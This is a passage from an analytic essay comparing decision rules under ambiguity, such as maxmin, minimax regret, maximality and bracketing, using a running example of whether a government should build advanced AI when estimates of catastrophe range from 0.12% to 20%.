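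The last column of the table shows how high the upper estimate could go before a government following each rule would stop building, if the lower estimate stays at 0.12%.

| Rule | Building | Never building | Choice | Switches at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, 20% weight on the upper estimate | 1.8 | 0 | Build | 24.5% |
| Hurwicz, 25% weight on the worst case | −0.2 | 0 | Never build | 19.6% |
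| Smooth, 20% weight on the upper estimate, strength 0.1 | −14.6 | 0 | Never build | 11.3% |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 30 | 9.76 | Never build | 9.9% |
| Maxmin | −30 | 0 | Never build | 5% |

### Ambiguity aversion is different from risk aversion

People can be cautious even when they know the probabilities. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) compares two bets on a fair coin. One wins 10 or loses 1, and the other wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both have an expected value of 4.5. Ambiguity aversion gives no reason to prefer either, since the odds are known. Risk-averse people, who care more about avoiding the worst outcome than about getting the best one, will prefer the small bet.

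In Buchak's theory, risk aversion changes how much weight a possible improvement gets and leaves the values of the outcomes unchanged. In the running example, building gives at least −190, plus an improvement of 200 if nothing goes wrong. Someone maximising expected value multiplies the 200 by its probability, 1 − *p*. On Buchak's theory, a risk-averse person may reasonably multiply it by something smaller, such as (1 − *p*)², which lowers the break-even probability of catastrophe from 5% to about 2.5%. If the first government, with its excellent evidence for 4.1%, were risk-averse in this way, it would value building at about −6 and refuse, even though it faces no ambiguity.

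The two attitudes can also lead to opposite policies. Buchak compares three ways of spending the same money, each adding 1 to expected value. A "steady increase" programme, such as distributing malaria nets, almost certainly does a small amount of good. "Existential insurance" lowers the chance of an outcome worth −100 by one percentage point. An "existential lottery ticket" raises the chance of an outcome worth 100 by one percentage point. Risk-averse donors prefer the insurance because it helps in the worst circumstances.

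Now suppose nobody knows how well the insurance works, and it might lower the chance of disaster by anything from zero to two percentage points. Its expected benefit is then between 0 and 2. A donor who puts 75% of the weight on the worst case values it at 0.5 and prefers the malaria nets. For a donor with both attitudes, the choice depends on which is stronger. Ambiguity aversion counts against building in the running example because building is the ambiguous option there, but it can also count against a safety programme whose effects nobody can measure, so it isn't a general argument for precaution.

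A government must also decide whose attitudes to risk and ambiguity to use. Buchak lists the decision-maker's own, those of the people affected, and some objective standard. Many people dislike both risk and ambiguity, so using either of the first two will often lead to caution. This argument is stronger for a government acting on behalf of millions than for a private donor, though it assumes that ambiguity aversion is worth respecting and not a mistake.

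### When to guard against the worst case

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Maximin* (2020) that focusing on the worst case is generally a "terrible idea" for regulation because it is likely to make people worse off. His exceptions include cases of Knightian uncertainty and worst cases so bad or so likely that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would already justify eliminating them.

In a later article, *‘We simply do not know’*, Sunstein suggests that AI may be such a case. He doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing between 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% as the probability of horrific harm from AI within 50 years. Some reply that people reveal probabilities by how they act. Sunstein answers that his two Labradors do too, whenever they decide how to react to cars and strangers. An observer could work out numbers from the dogs' behaviour, but that would not show that anyone ought to act on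 those numbers.

Sunstein draws on John Rawls, who thought it made sense to look only at the worst that could happen when three conditions hold together:

- The chooser can't assign probabilities to the outcomes, or is extremely unsure of them.
- The chooser cares very little about gaining more than the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

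The philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle on these conditions in 2006. In an example that Sunstein quotes, option A will either win you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either win you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each outcome is, you should choose B, since the extra $50 isn't worth an unknown chance of being shot. Gardiner adds that the threat has to be realistic, and thinks climate change and genetically modified crops both qualify. Sunstein observes that the crops example now looks badly dated, which shows how easily people can misjudge a new technology. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes whether Gardiner's principle fits people's intuitions even about the standard environmental cases.

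Advanced AI arguably meets the conditions about probabilities and unacceptable outcomes. The condition that people should care little about the gains is much harder to defend, and Sunstein says that eliminating AI's worst cases would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. In the running example, someone who cared little about these gains should lower the payoff for building safely from 10. If the payoff were 1, the break-even probability would fall to about 0.5%. Much of what makes Gardiner's example convincing is therefore already in the payoffs, so a person with a precise credence can take it into account too.

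Rawls's rule is also more extreme than Gilboa and Schmeidler's. An official following Rawls's rule would compare the worst outcomes, −190 and 0, and refuse to build however unlikely a catastrophe was. Under the maxmin rule, the official compares worst *expected* values. If *p* is between 0.02% and 0.05%, building has an expected value of at least 9.9, so the official builds. Sunstein concedes that an unqualified focus on the worst case could force regulators to eliminate a harm even if they know its probability lies in a range that low. This objection applies to comparing worst outcomes, not to maxmin.

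Sunstein would ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives and how much people would lose by avoiding it. He concludes that strong protective measures against possible catastrophes, including those from AI, are reasonable when waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He adds, "And if we end up taking too many precautions, well, so be it." But his article also gives a good reason to worry about taking too many. A society might face 10, 20 or 1,000 potentially catastrophic hazards with unknown probabilities. If it spent heavily to eliminate even one, it might have nothing left to deal with a very bad hazard that had a 90% chance of happening.

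### The highest probability in the set

A more serious problem for maxmin is that one extreme estimate can determine the decision, however many forecasters disagree with it. Suppose 999 forecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and one puts it at 6%. If the credal set includes all their estimates, the worst expected value of building is −2, so a government following maxmin refuses to build.

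Even under the milder rules, the lone forecaster can still stop the government from building. If that forecaster says 99%, the worst expected value of building is −188. A government that minimises regret then refuses to build, and one that uses the Hurwicz rule builds only if it gives the worst case less than about 5% of the weight. The smooth model lets the government give the lone forecaster very little weight, but a weight of one in 230 million is enough to stop it building if φ(*x*) = −exp(−0.1*x*) and the rest of the weight is on 0.1%. If the 0.1 in φ is replaced with 0.01, the weight would have to be at least 1.7%. Anyone using the smooth model has to choose φ with these extreme cases in mind.

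The obvious defence is that a credal set shouldn't include every opinion. Gardiner, for example, requires threats to be realistic. Carpenter and colleagues propose a procedure that might also narrow the set. One team writes detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes, and insurance underwriters separately estimate how likely and how costly each one is. Carpenter and colleagues expect this to restrain excessive pessimism as well as complacency, since even frightening scenarios would have to withstand the underwriters' scrutiny.

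A filter still needs a cutoff. In the running example, a government following maxmin will build if the highest probability in its set is 4% and refuse if it is 6%. If the evidence doesn't justify a precise credence of 4% over one of 6%, it is hard to see what could justify ending the set at 4% rather than 6%. Maxmin moves the arbitrary number from the middle of the range to the top, where there is usually even less evidence. That doesn't matter if every reasonable set extends well above 5%, but sceptics about AI risk would deny that every reasonable set does.

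### Sunk costs and unwanted information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, object to ambiguity aversion itself. They argue that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists consider absurd. They use Gilboa and Schmeidler's test, which counts a choice as rational if the person would not regret it after seeing it analysed, and apply it to what Ellsberg's choices imply when decisions are made in sequence.

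Ellsberg's urn can illustrate one of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's examples about sunk costs. Before the draw, you may pay $10 for a ticket that pays $100 if the ball is yellow. After the draw, someone tells you whether it is yellow. If it isn't, you get a free choice between a $100 bet on red and a $100 bet on black.

If you are ambiguity-averse and have no ticket, you plan to bet on red, because that plan gives you a known 1/3 chance of winning, while planning to bet on black gives you a chance somewhere between 0 and 2/3. If you have the ticket, you plan to bet on black, because you then win on black or yellow, with a known chance of 2/3, while planning to bet on red means winning on red or yellow, with a chance between 1/3 and 1. Once you learn that the ball isn't yellow, the ticket is worthless and the two situations differ only in the $10 you have already spent. If you stick to your plan,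 your bet depends on a sunk cost.

You could instead decide again after someone tells you about the ball. Red then has a chance between 1/3 and 1, and black a chance between 0 and 2/3, so under maxmin you drop your plan and bet on red. If you have a ticket and can foresee this, you will want to bet on black now, before anyone tells you about the ball, and you would pay up to about $33 to avoid being told. Elga objected to maxmin because of this aversion to information.

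Economists know of a partial repair that restricts which sets of probabilities a person may hold, given the order in which information will arrive. It has a serious drawback in this example, because the player would have to give up the 1/3 chance of red, the only probability that the urn makes clear. The alternative is to defend sticking to the plan. The player chose the ticket and the bet on black together because each offset the other's risk, and a person can have a reason to carry out a good plan after part of it has lapsed. This defense requires rejecting Elga's claim that Sally must choose the same way whatever she has turned down before.

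Al-Najjar and Weinstein's critique doesn't cover every cautious rule, because they set aside minimax regret and approaches that give up completeness. Sujoy Mukerji, who helped develop the smooth model, replied in *Foundations of ambiguity and economic modeling* that many of their arguments don't apply to newer models, and that Ellsberg's examples are too narrow a setting for judging whether ambiguity aversion is sensible. In *Rejoinder*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) granted that the standard theory doesn't explain what makes a belief reasonable. That is a large concession for AI, where the difficulty is that nobody can show which estimate is reasonable.

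Like Elga's bets, these paradoxes have little bearing on a single, irreversible decision to build, but they would matter to a government that planned to fund research into the risk before deciding. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think Ellsberg's players were guarding against a rigged urn, and they accept that such wariness is rational when someone really could manipulate the odds. Companies that want to build advanced AI know the most about their systems and gain if governments believe the risk is small, so a government could reasonably discount their estimates while keeping precise credences.

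### Ambiguity about the world or about one's own effect

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill (2021) give a separate reply to ambiguity aversion. They defend strong longtermism, roughly the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. They consider the objection that an ambiguity-averse donor should buy malaria nets rather than fund AI safety, because the benefits of AI safety spending are much more ambiguous. They answer partly that ambiguity aversion is irrational, but they give no argument of their own for this. Instead, they cite Al-Najjar and Weinstein and rely on what they call a fairly widespread consensus. That consensus is weaker support than it sounds, because the main paradoxes for ambiguity aversion concern sequences of choices and some philosophers defend ambiguity aversion.

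Greaves and MacAskill's other answer is better. A donor can be averse to ambiguity about how the world will turn out or about how much difference the donation will make, and they think an altruist should care about how the world turns out. Suppose a government has already decided to build advanced AI and can pay 1 for a safety measure that would halve *p*.

| | At *p* = 0.12% | At *p* = 20% | Worst case |
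|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome without the measure | 9.76 | −30 | −30 |
| Outcome with the measure | 8.88 | −11 | −11 |
| Difference the measure makes | −0.88 | 19 | −0.88 |

A government that applies maxmin to the difference it makes will reject the measure, because the money is probably wasted if the sceptics are right. If it applies maxmin to the outcome instead, it will fund the measure, which raises the worst case from −30 to −11. Although the measure's benefit is highly uncertain, the measure also halves the gap between the best and worst expected values, and so reduces the ambiguity the government faces.

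Buchak's result favouring malaria nets depends on the same point, because the chance of disaster is known at the outset and only the effect of the insurance is ambiguous. Buchak notes that an ambiguity-averse donor may prefer a programme that hedges against ambiguity already in the world. Greaves and MacAskill think the chance of human extinction is ambiguous in this way, with published estimates from around 1% to 50%, and see no reason to expect work such as pandemic preparedness to make it more ambiguous. Their argument is weaker for AI safety measures that could backfire, for instance by encouraging companies to build more dangerous systems. If the measure in the table might raise *p* from 20% to 25%, its worst case would be −41, and a government following maxmin would reject it whichever way it counted.

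## The case that wide intervals leave the choice open

The cautious rules turn the interval from 0.12% to 20% into a definite instruction, which is almost always not to build. Some philosophers think the evidence doesn't justify a definite instruction. If it supports only an interval, and the options rank differently at the two ends, they see no basis for calling either option better.

### Maximality

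Under maximality, you prefer one option to another only if it has higher expected value under every probability in your credal set. You may choose any option as long as you prefer no other option to it. In the running example, the interval from 0.12% to 20% includes probabilities above and below the break-even point, so you prefer neither option and may choose either.

Finding both options permissible is different from thinking them equally good. Suppose the payoff for building safely rises from 10 to 11. A government that was indifferent before would now have to build, but one following maximality would not, because the break-even probability rises only to about 5.5%, still inside the interval. Both options stay permissible for any payoff between about 0.23 and 47.5.

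A wide interval doesn't always leave the choice open, because maximality compares options one probability at a time. For example, the safety measure costs 1 and halves *p*. If *p* is between 2% and 20%, the expected value of building runs from 6 down to −30 without the measure and from 7 down to −11 with it. These ranges overlap, but building with the measure is better at every probability in the interval, by 1 at 2% rising to 19 at 20%. Maximality therefore requires the measure. If the interval started at 0.12%, where the measure isn't worth its cost, the measure would be optional.

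### Mogensen's argument from cluelessness

Philosophers call people clueless when they can't tell which of two options has better consequences overall. Mogensen (2019) illustrates the problem in *Maximal cluelessness* with the story of a priest in Passau who, as a boy, is supposed to have saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube.

Mogensen's main example is a choice between two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bed nets for about $4.50 each and, according to the charity evaluator GiveWell, saves a young child's life for roughly $4,500. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant the wish of a critically ill child, such as a boy who spent a day in San Francisco as Batman's sidekick. The nets look like the obvious choice for anyone who wants to do as much good as possible. Mogensen argues that such a donor may not have to prefer them:

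1. Nearly all of the difference in expected value between the two donations comes from their effects on the long-term future. By one estimate that Mogensen cites, lowering the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives.
2. The evidence about those effects conflicts. Saving children may increase the population, or it may shrink it, since parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer. A larger population could produce more inventions or do more environmental damage, and either could change the risk of extinction.
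3. Evidence this poor warrants a credal set, and the set should be wide enough to include some probabilities under which Make-A-Wish does more good.
4. Under maximality, the donor therefore does not have to prefer the nets.

Step 3 is the weakest, and Mogensen admits that it rests largely on intuition. There is no accepted theory of how wide a credal set should be. A counterexample from the philosopher James Joyce defeats the proposal that the set should include every chance the evidence leaves open. In his example, you draw a coin at random from an urn in which every coin biased towards heads is matched by another equally biased towards tails. The coin could have almost any chance of landing heads, yet your credence in heads should be exactly 50%. So the mere possibility that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20% doesn't show that 20% belongs in a government's credal set.

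Mogensen does not insist on maximality either, and claims only that nobody can rule it out, since every rival has drawbacks too. Maxmin, for instance, requires people to be pessimistic, when rationality at most permits it. Mogensen is inclined to believe the usual advice about where to give is right, but knows of no decision theory that supports it without understating how uncertain the long-term future is.

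The paper extends the argument to work on preventing extinction, including efforts to spread awareness of the dangers of AI. Mogensen doubts that donors have to favour such work, since there is little evidence that it succeeds and little prospect of getting any. Unlike the argument about charities, the running example doesn't depend on giving the far future its full weight, because a catastrophe could kill people who are alive now. A government that cared only about them could still be unable to narrow the 0.12%–20% interval.

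### DiGiovanni's pause example

DiGiovanni defends imprecise credences more directly, by asking whether pausing AI development would reduce the risk of existential catastrophe. A pause could give safety researchers time to catch up and governments time to prepare. But it might come while the leading models were still too different from the dangerous ones for researchers to learn much from them. Computing power and better algorithms could accumulate during the pause and make progress dangerously fast afterwards. If only careful developers obeyed the pause, reckless ones could use the time to become more dangerous.

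Someone could think hard about all this and still be unable to say that a pause is more likely to help than to backfire, or that the two are equally likely. If pressed, they would guess that a pause would help, but the guess would feel arbitrary. DiGiovanni represents this state of mind with a credal interval of 45% to 65% for the claim that a pause would reduce the risk. The interval is only illustrative, and DiGiovanni isn't confident that the evidence about pausing is this unclear.

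Suppose for simplicity that supporting a pause is worth 1 if the pause helps and −1 if it backfires, and that doing nothing is worth 0. If *q* is the probability that the pause helps, supporting it has an expected value of 2*q* − 1, which runs from −0.1 when *q* is 45% to 0.3 when *q* is 65%. Maximality permits both supporting the pause and doing nothing.

One could average the probabilities in the set, but DiGiovanni replies that there is nothing left from which to derive the weights, since the set is already supposed to describe everything the person believes. The result of using equal weights depends on how one describes the problem. In an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. The chance that the next cube has a side shorter than half a metre is 1/2 if all lengths are equally likely, 1/4 if all face areas are, and 1/8 if all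 volumes are. Estimates of AI risk raise the same difficulty, since the two ways of pooling 0.12% and 20% lead to opposite choices.

DiGiovanni doubts that superforecasters' skill carries over to unprecedented events, and also notes that their record may justify precision to the nearest percentage point but not to several more decimal places. Modest imprecision about each part of a forecast can also compound. Suppose a catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, each with a probability between 50% and 70% if the earlier ones have happened. The probability of catastrophe is then between 1.6% and 11.8%, which leaves the choice in the running example open.

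### Mild sweetening

A mild sweetening is a small improvement to one option, or a small piece of evidence in its favour. In DiGiovanni's example, you give some weight to the nearly 34,000 people who signed an open letter calling for a pause, and the number later grows to 40,000. If your credence that a pause would help had been exactly 50%, any new evidence for it would oblige you to support the pause. If your credence had instead ranged from 45% to 65%, the extra signatures would not necessarily oblige you to support it.

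Suppose the extra signatures are 1.05 times as likely if a pause would help as if it would backfire. By Bayes' theorem, the odds under every probability in your set rise by 5%, and the interval becomes 46.2% to 66.1%. You have taken the evidence into account, but the interval still contains 50%, so you may still choose either option. The evidence would have to multiply the original odds by more than 1.22 to settle the choice in favour of a pause, or divide them by more than 1.86 to settle it against.

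In the running example, the evidence would have to be much stronger. It would make building obligatory only if it cut the odds of catastrophe by a factor of more than 4.75, bringing the top of the interval from 20% to below 5%. It would make never building obligatory only if it multiplied the odds by about 44. Research that produced only weak evidence would leave both options permissible, which affects how much such research is worth.

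### Choosing on other grounds

DiGiovanni accepts that everyone has to choose, but points out that people can choose for reasons other than total consequences. Many moral views imply a duty to end ongoing atrocities, which DiGiovanni thinks is a reason to work against factory farming. Moral rules, such as those against lying or breaking promises, should also count for more when nobody can show that violating them would do a great deal of good. A government might refuse to build advanced AI because the people who would bear the risk have not agreed to it.

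Another response is to think more about how to decide. DiGiovanni borrows a comparison with someone who sits down at a poker table without knowing the rules or even what a card game is. They could assign probabilities to a very confused picture of the game and maximise expected value, but it would make more sense to find out first what everyone is doing. This advice is more useful to a donor who can wait than to a government whose rivals are already building advanced AI.

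A drawback of using other reasons to choose between two options that maximality permits is that the size of the possible losses no longer affects the choice. In the running example, building could be worth as little as −30 in expectation, and it would be odd for a government to build anyway because of a minor promise to an AI company. Someone who uses other moral reasons to make the choice also needs a view about how strong those reasons must be when the stakes are high.

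### Bracketing

Bracketing is a more systematic way to choose. A donor may have no idea how bed nets will affect the far future, but knows that they are good for the children who sleep under them. It seems strange that ignorance about everyone else should cancel this reason. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, develop the thought into two rules:

- **Bottom-up bracketing** sets aside everyone for whom it is unclear which option is better, and adds up the effects on the people who remain.
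- **Top-down bracketing** looks for the largest groups of people for whom it is clear which option is better in total, and follows the verdict of those groups.

Bottom-up and top-down bracketing can both favour bed nets over granting wishes, but they sometimes disagree. One example is a policy that is certain to take 1 from Carla. Depending on a fact about which you are clueless, it will also either give Ann 10 and take 5 from Ben, or give Ben 10 and take 5 from Ann. You can't tell which of Ann and Ben the policy would help, so bottom-up bracketing counts only Carla and rejects it. Top-down bracketing considers all three people together and accepts it, because the total benefit exceeds the total harm by 4 either way.

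*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), a pseudonymous entry in the 2026 essay competition on unawareness, defends the bottom-up rule. On this view, reasons to help come from individual people, and Carla is the only one who clearly has a complaint. The view is attractive when the other effects are inscrutable, but less so here, because you know that the policy does more good than harm in total.

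Both versions of bracketing can rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Kollin and colleagues respond with a version for sequences of choices that prevents people from losing out by going round the circle. A more practical difficulty is that the effects on different groups can clearly support opposite choices. Eating less meat spares farmed animals, but it may also leave more room for wild animals, whose lives may be worse than no life at all. If nobody can say which effect is larger, top-down bracketing gives no answer.

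Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours causes with near-term benefits over attempts to improve the far future. It isn't obvious which of these groups AI safety belongs to. A commenter on a forum post also called *Bracketing cluelessness* observed that AI could soon kill the people who receive the bed nets. If so, AI risk still matters to the decision even if we ignore the far future.

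In the running example, it is unclear for most people alive today whether building advanced AI would be good for them, so bottom-up bracketing would set most of them aside. Those left might include patients with a few months to live whom only advanced AI could cure. They have little to lose from a catastrophe, and building advanced AI would benefit them at every probability in the interval. Perhaps their interests should count extra, but it is hard to accept that those interests should decide the question for everyone else.

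### The same verdict as even odds

The competition drew 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*), and several attacked maximality. The judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, one of the inventors of bracketing. They praised the winning entries but said their minds had not significantly changed. This is weak evidence against the objections, because all three judges had helped develop the ideas under attack.

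*A note against the maximality rule* points out that you may support a pause, oppose it or do nothing whether your credence is 45% to 65% or exactly 50%. The interval was supposed to record that the evidence leans somewhat towards a pause, but this information has no effect on the choice. The essay compares maximality to motivated reasoning, because a single plausible scenario against each option makes them all permissible, however unlikely some of the scenarios are.

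The two verdicts differ because, with the 6,000 extra signatures, someone at exactly 50% would have to support the pause, but someone with the interval would not. However, the objection is right that an interval from 49% to 95% would also leave the choice open, even though the evidence would then lean heavily towards a pause. This counts against maximality, not against imprecise credences, because someone with the same interval who followed the Hurwicz rule, with equal weight on the best and worst cases, would have to support the pause.

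Other critics object to the interval itself. In an exchange on *Maximality seems asymmetrical and losing information?*, one participant argued that a forecaster who reports a probability of 10% to 40% should either combine the analysis into one number or explain what would make each end correct. Without that explanation, the participant said, a reader would reasonably weight the ends equally and use 25%. The reply was that this criticizes imprecise credences, not maximality. That seems correct, since anyone who can weight the two ends already has a precise credence.

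### One probability against all the others

Magnus Vinding's prize-winning entry, *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026), objects to how much influence a single probability can have under maximality. In the paper's example, a group of beings will be tortured for life unless you act. The expected effect of acting ranges from preventing all of the torture to adding a nanosecond of it. Maximality permits you to do nothing because of that nanosecond.

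The earlier case of the lone forecaster who says 6% when 999 others say 0.1% has the same structure. Maximality is milder than maxmin there, since it permits building as well as refusing. But it still permits the government to refuse because of one person's opinion, and so to give up an expected value of 9.8 by the other 999 forecasters' estimate.

A commenter on Vinding's essay answered that a probability belongs in a credal set only if the evidence gives no reason to prefer another one to it. If 6% is less plausible than 0.1%, it should be left out, and if it is not less plausible, the number of people who reject it doesn't matter. This answers the complaint about numbers well, but it relies heavily on where the edge of the set lies, and DiGiovanni concedes that the edge is vague. The evidence doesn't seem to favour an interval from 45% to 65% over one from 42% to 66%.

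When the bottom of your interval is near 50%, a small amount of evidence can determine whether you must support a pause. Suppose you receive five independent pieces of evidence in favour of a pause, each as strong as the extra signatures. After the first four, the bottom of your interval is still just below 50%, and you may support the pause or not. After the fifth, you must support it. Vinding finds it implausible that the fifth piece should create this obligation when it is no stronger than the others.

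Another competition entry proposed a fix called trimmed maximality, which ignores the probabilities in a small margin at each edge of the credal set. One option then counts as better than another if it has higher expected value under all the remaining probabilities. The entrant admits that the size of the margin is arbitrary, but argues that a margin of zero is no less arbitrary and gives the least plausible probabilities as much influence as the most plausible ones.

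Trimming would help with the lone forecaster. If the interval runs from 0.1% to 6%, removing a little over 17% of its width from each end leaves only probabilities below 5%, and the government must build. However, one probability just inside the edge of the trimmed set can still leave the choice open, so trimming moves the abrupt cutoff but doesn't remove it.

Nor does a small margin settle the running example. Removing a tenth of the width from each end of the interval from 0.12% to 20% leaves 2.1% to 18%, which still contains the break-even probability. A larger margin can settle it either way, depending on the scale:

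| Removed from each end | Scale | What remains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Probability | 2.1% to 18% | Either is permitted |
| 30% | Probability | 6.1% to 14% | Never build |
| 30% | Log odds | 0.6% to 4.8% | Build |

The choice of scale therefore matters for trimming in the same way as for averaging. Trimming is a reasonable response to a few outlying probabilities, but it can't resolve a disagreement as wide as the one between the two groups of forecasters.

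### Degrees of preference

Vinding would replace the sharp cutoff with a scale, so that one option can be better than another to a greater or lesser degree. One measure the essay explores is the difference between the midpoints of the two options' ranges of expected values, divided by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. A score of 1 or more means that the first option's lowest expected value is at least as high as the second's highest. In the running example, building has a midpoint of −10.12 and a half-width of 19.88, while never building has a fixed value of 0. Building therefore scores about −0.51, a moderate preference against it.

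Clifton objected that this measure violates independence, the principle that adding the same consequences to both options should never change which is better. Suppose A has expected values of 1, −1, −1 and −1 under four probability functions, and B has 0, 0, 0 and −2. A's midpoint is 0 and B's is −1, so A is better. Now add something with expected values of −1, −1, 1 and 1 to both. A's midpoint falls to −1 and B's rises to 0, so B is better. Vinding thinks this reversal may be acceptable, since the addition changes how good or bad things could be overall, and considers it less implausible than the torture example. But it would be awkward in policy, because the ranking of two AI laws could depend on an unrelated risk that neither affects.

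DiGiovanni expressed some sympathy for Vinding's criticism of maximality but doubted that degrees of preference would solve the problem. When people try to account for everything they may have overlooked, DiGiovanni sees no reason to say that the best case for an action is further from zero than the worst case, so the degree of preference is itself unclear. Insensitivity to mild sweetening would also remain, because a little evidence need not make an unclear degree clearly positive. Vinding replied that degrees would leave fewer choices open than maximality does, and that the evidence for the best strategies is stronger than the evidence against them. Whether the evidence is stronger has to be judged separately for each AI policy, because no decision rule can settle it.

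### Options that are never best

Aldred and Tremlett report that Elliott Thornley raised a different objection to maximality in his essay, which won first prize. Suppose you are so clueless about some claim that your credal interval for it runs from below 1% to above 99%. You can choose a gamble that saves 100 lives if the claim is true, a gamble that saves 100 if it is false, or an option that saves one life for certain. Each gamble saves less than one life in expectation under some probability in your set, so maximality permits you to save just the one. Yet under every probability, at least one of the gambles saves 50 or more lives in expectation.

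Thornley's remedy is to toss a fair coin to choose between the gambles. This saves 50 lives in expectation whatever the probability of the claim, so once the coin toss is an option, maximality forbids saving only one. More generally, under standard assumptions, if an option is not best under any probability in the set, some random mixture of the other options beats it under all of them. Thornley concludes that people should choose an option that is uniquely best under at least one probability in the set.

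A rule that permits only options that are best under at least one probability would exclude many options without requiring a precise credence. Clifton replied that being best under one probability is very weak support, since the same option may be terrible under another. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one probability, and leaving to campaign for a pause might be best under another. The rule also doesn't settle whether to build or never build in the running example, because each is best under some of the probabilities from 0.12% to 20%.

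### Objections to the whole view

Vague edges are also a problem for imprecise credences. The main reason for adopting them was that any single number would be arbitrary, but an interval requires two numbers. DiGiovanni replies that an interval is still less arbitrary than a point, and that the numbers only roughly model a state of mind that has no exact boundaries. This is reasonable as a description of belief, but an official following maximality, like one following maxmin, still needs to know whether the set ends above or below 5%.

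A different worry is that the reasoning behind cluelessness would also justify radical scepticism, such as doubt about whether the external world exists. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026) likens the two positions. People can reasonably believe in tables and chairs even though nobody can refute a determined sceptic to the sceptic's satisfaction. Similarly, they might reasonably believe that some actions do more good than others without being able to prove it.

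DiGiovanni answers that imprecise credences do not change ordinary decisions. No plausible probability function makes walking blindly in the road safer than using the pavement, so maximality gives the expected verdict. It gives no verdict about total consequences, and DiGiovanni attributes this to the aim rather than the rule, because impartial concern for the whole future is extraordinarily demanding. This defence works for bed nets but is less convincing for AI, because avoiding a catastrophe in the next few decades is an ordinary aim, and maximality gives no verdict on that either if the interval is wide enough.

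The comparison with scepticism is limited because almost everyone believes in the external world, whereas well-informed people's estimates of AI risk differ by a factor of more than 100. A concerned forecaster may be entitled to dismiss an estimate of 0.12% without convincing those who doubt the risk, and they may be entitled to dismiss an estimate of 20%. Each side would then have a narrower interval and a clear choice, but a government deciding between them would still need a reason to side with one.

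## The case for policy that does not rest on probabilities of catastrophe

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on a probability of AI catastrophe, because nobody currently has good grounds for any particular one. They do accept that one-off events can have probabilities.

### Grounds for a probability

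Most risk estimates are inductive, meaning they come from records of similar events. An insurer judges a driver by the accidents of similar drivers. Choosing different records might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. The choice is harder in geopolitics, where a forecaster in 2015 could have compared a Greek exit from the euro with failed negotiations or with countries leaving treaties. People have compared human extinction by AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

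A deductive estimate comes from a trusted model of how something works. Asteroid risk is the best example. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones that nobody has seen. They also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies long enough to ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and politics. Some researchers predict when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a brain, but that assumption is shaky and has no bearing on whether people would lose control of the AI.

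The only remaining basis for an estimate is the forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". Even in the tournament they consider the best of its kind, experts who had spent months trying to persuade each other gave estimates that differed by a factor of more than 100. The experts' written reasons were mostly ordinary speculation, such as that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster.

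A good track record could still justify trusting a judgement that nobody can explain, but not when the question is very unlike those in the record. We wouldn't believe an excellent election forecaster who announced that aliens would land within a year, and Narayanan and Kapoor think AI extinction is about as far from anything forecasters have practised on. They add that a track record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, and those probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. One reports them exactly, and the other never reports less than 1%. It would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would get the better score under the logarithmic rule, and around a trillion under the Brier score, another common measure.

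This is a good reason to distrust the difference between forecasts of 1% and one in a million, but a much weaker reason to distrust a forecast of 20%. By the same calculation, the number of forecasts needed to detect a forecaster's minimum under the logarithmic rule falls with the fourth power of that minimum, so a forecaster who never went below 20% could be detected after hundreds or thousands of forecasts. In the running example, a government would also build at either 1% or one in a million, so the difference matters only if the break-even probability is far below 5%.

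Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting, and the logarithmic scoring rule gives an unlimited penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that unsure forecasters should report the high end of their range. But they acknowledge in a footnote that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the mean, which undercuts this inference. The mean can be well above the median when a range is lopsided, but it is still the right number to use for a one-off choice.

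### Reasons a government can defend

Narayanan and Kapoor hold governments to a higher standard than companies, which can act on a hunch, because a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government banned the open release of AI models, it would have to justify the ban to the companies and users who lose by it. Telling them that forecasters think the risk is 10% would not be enough unless the forecasters could explain how they arrived at that number. The burden of proof therefore falls on people who want restrictions.

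The principle covers what a government forbids, but its implications for what a government allows are less clear. People who could die in a catastrophe may also want a justification, and the belief that the risk is tiny is controversial too. Governments often stop some people from imposing risks on others before everyone agrees about the size of the risk. The argument gives a government a reason not to present 20% as an established fact, but it doesn't show that building should be the default.

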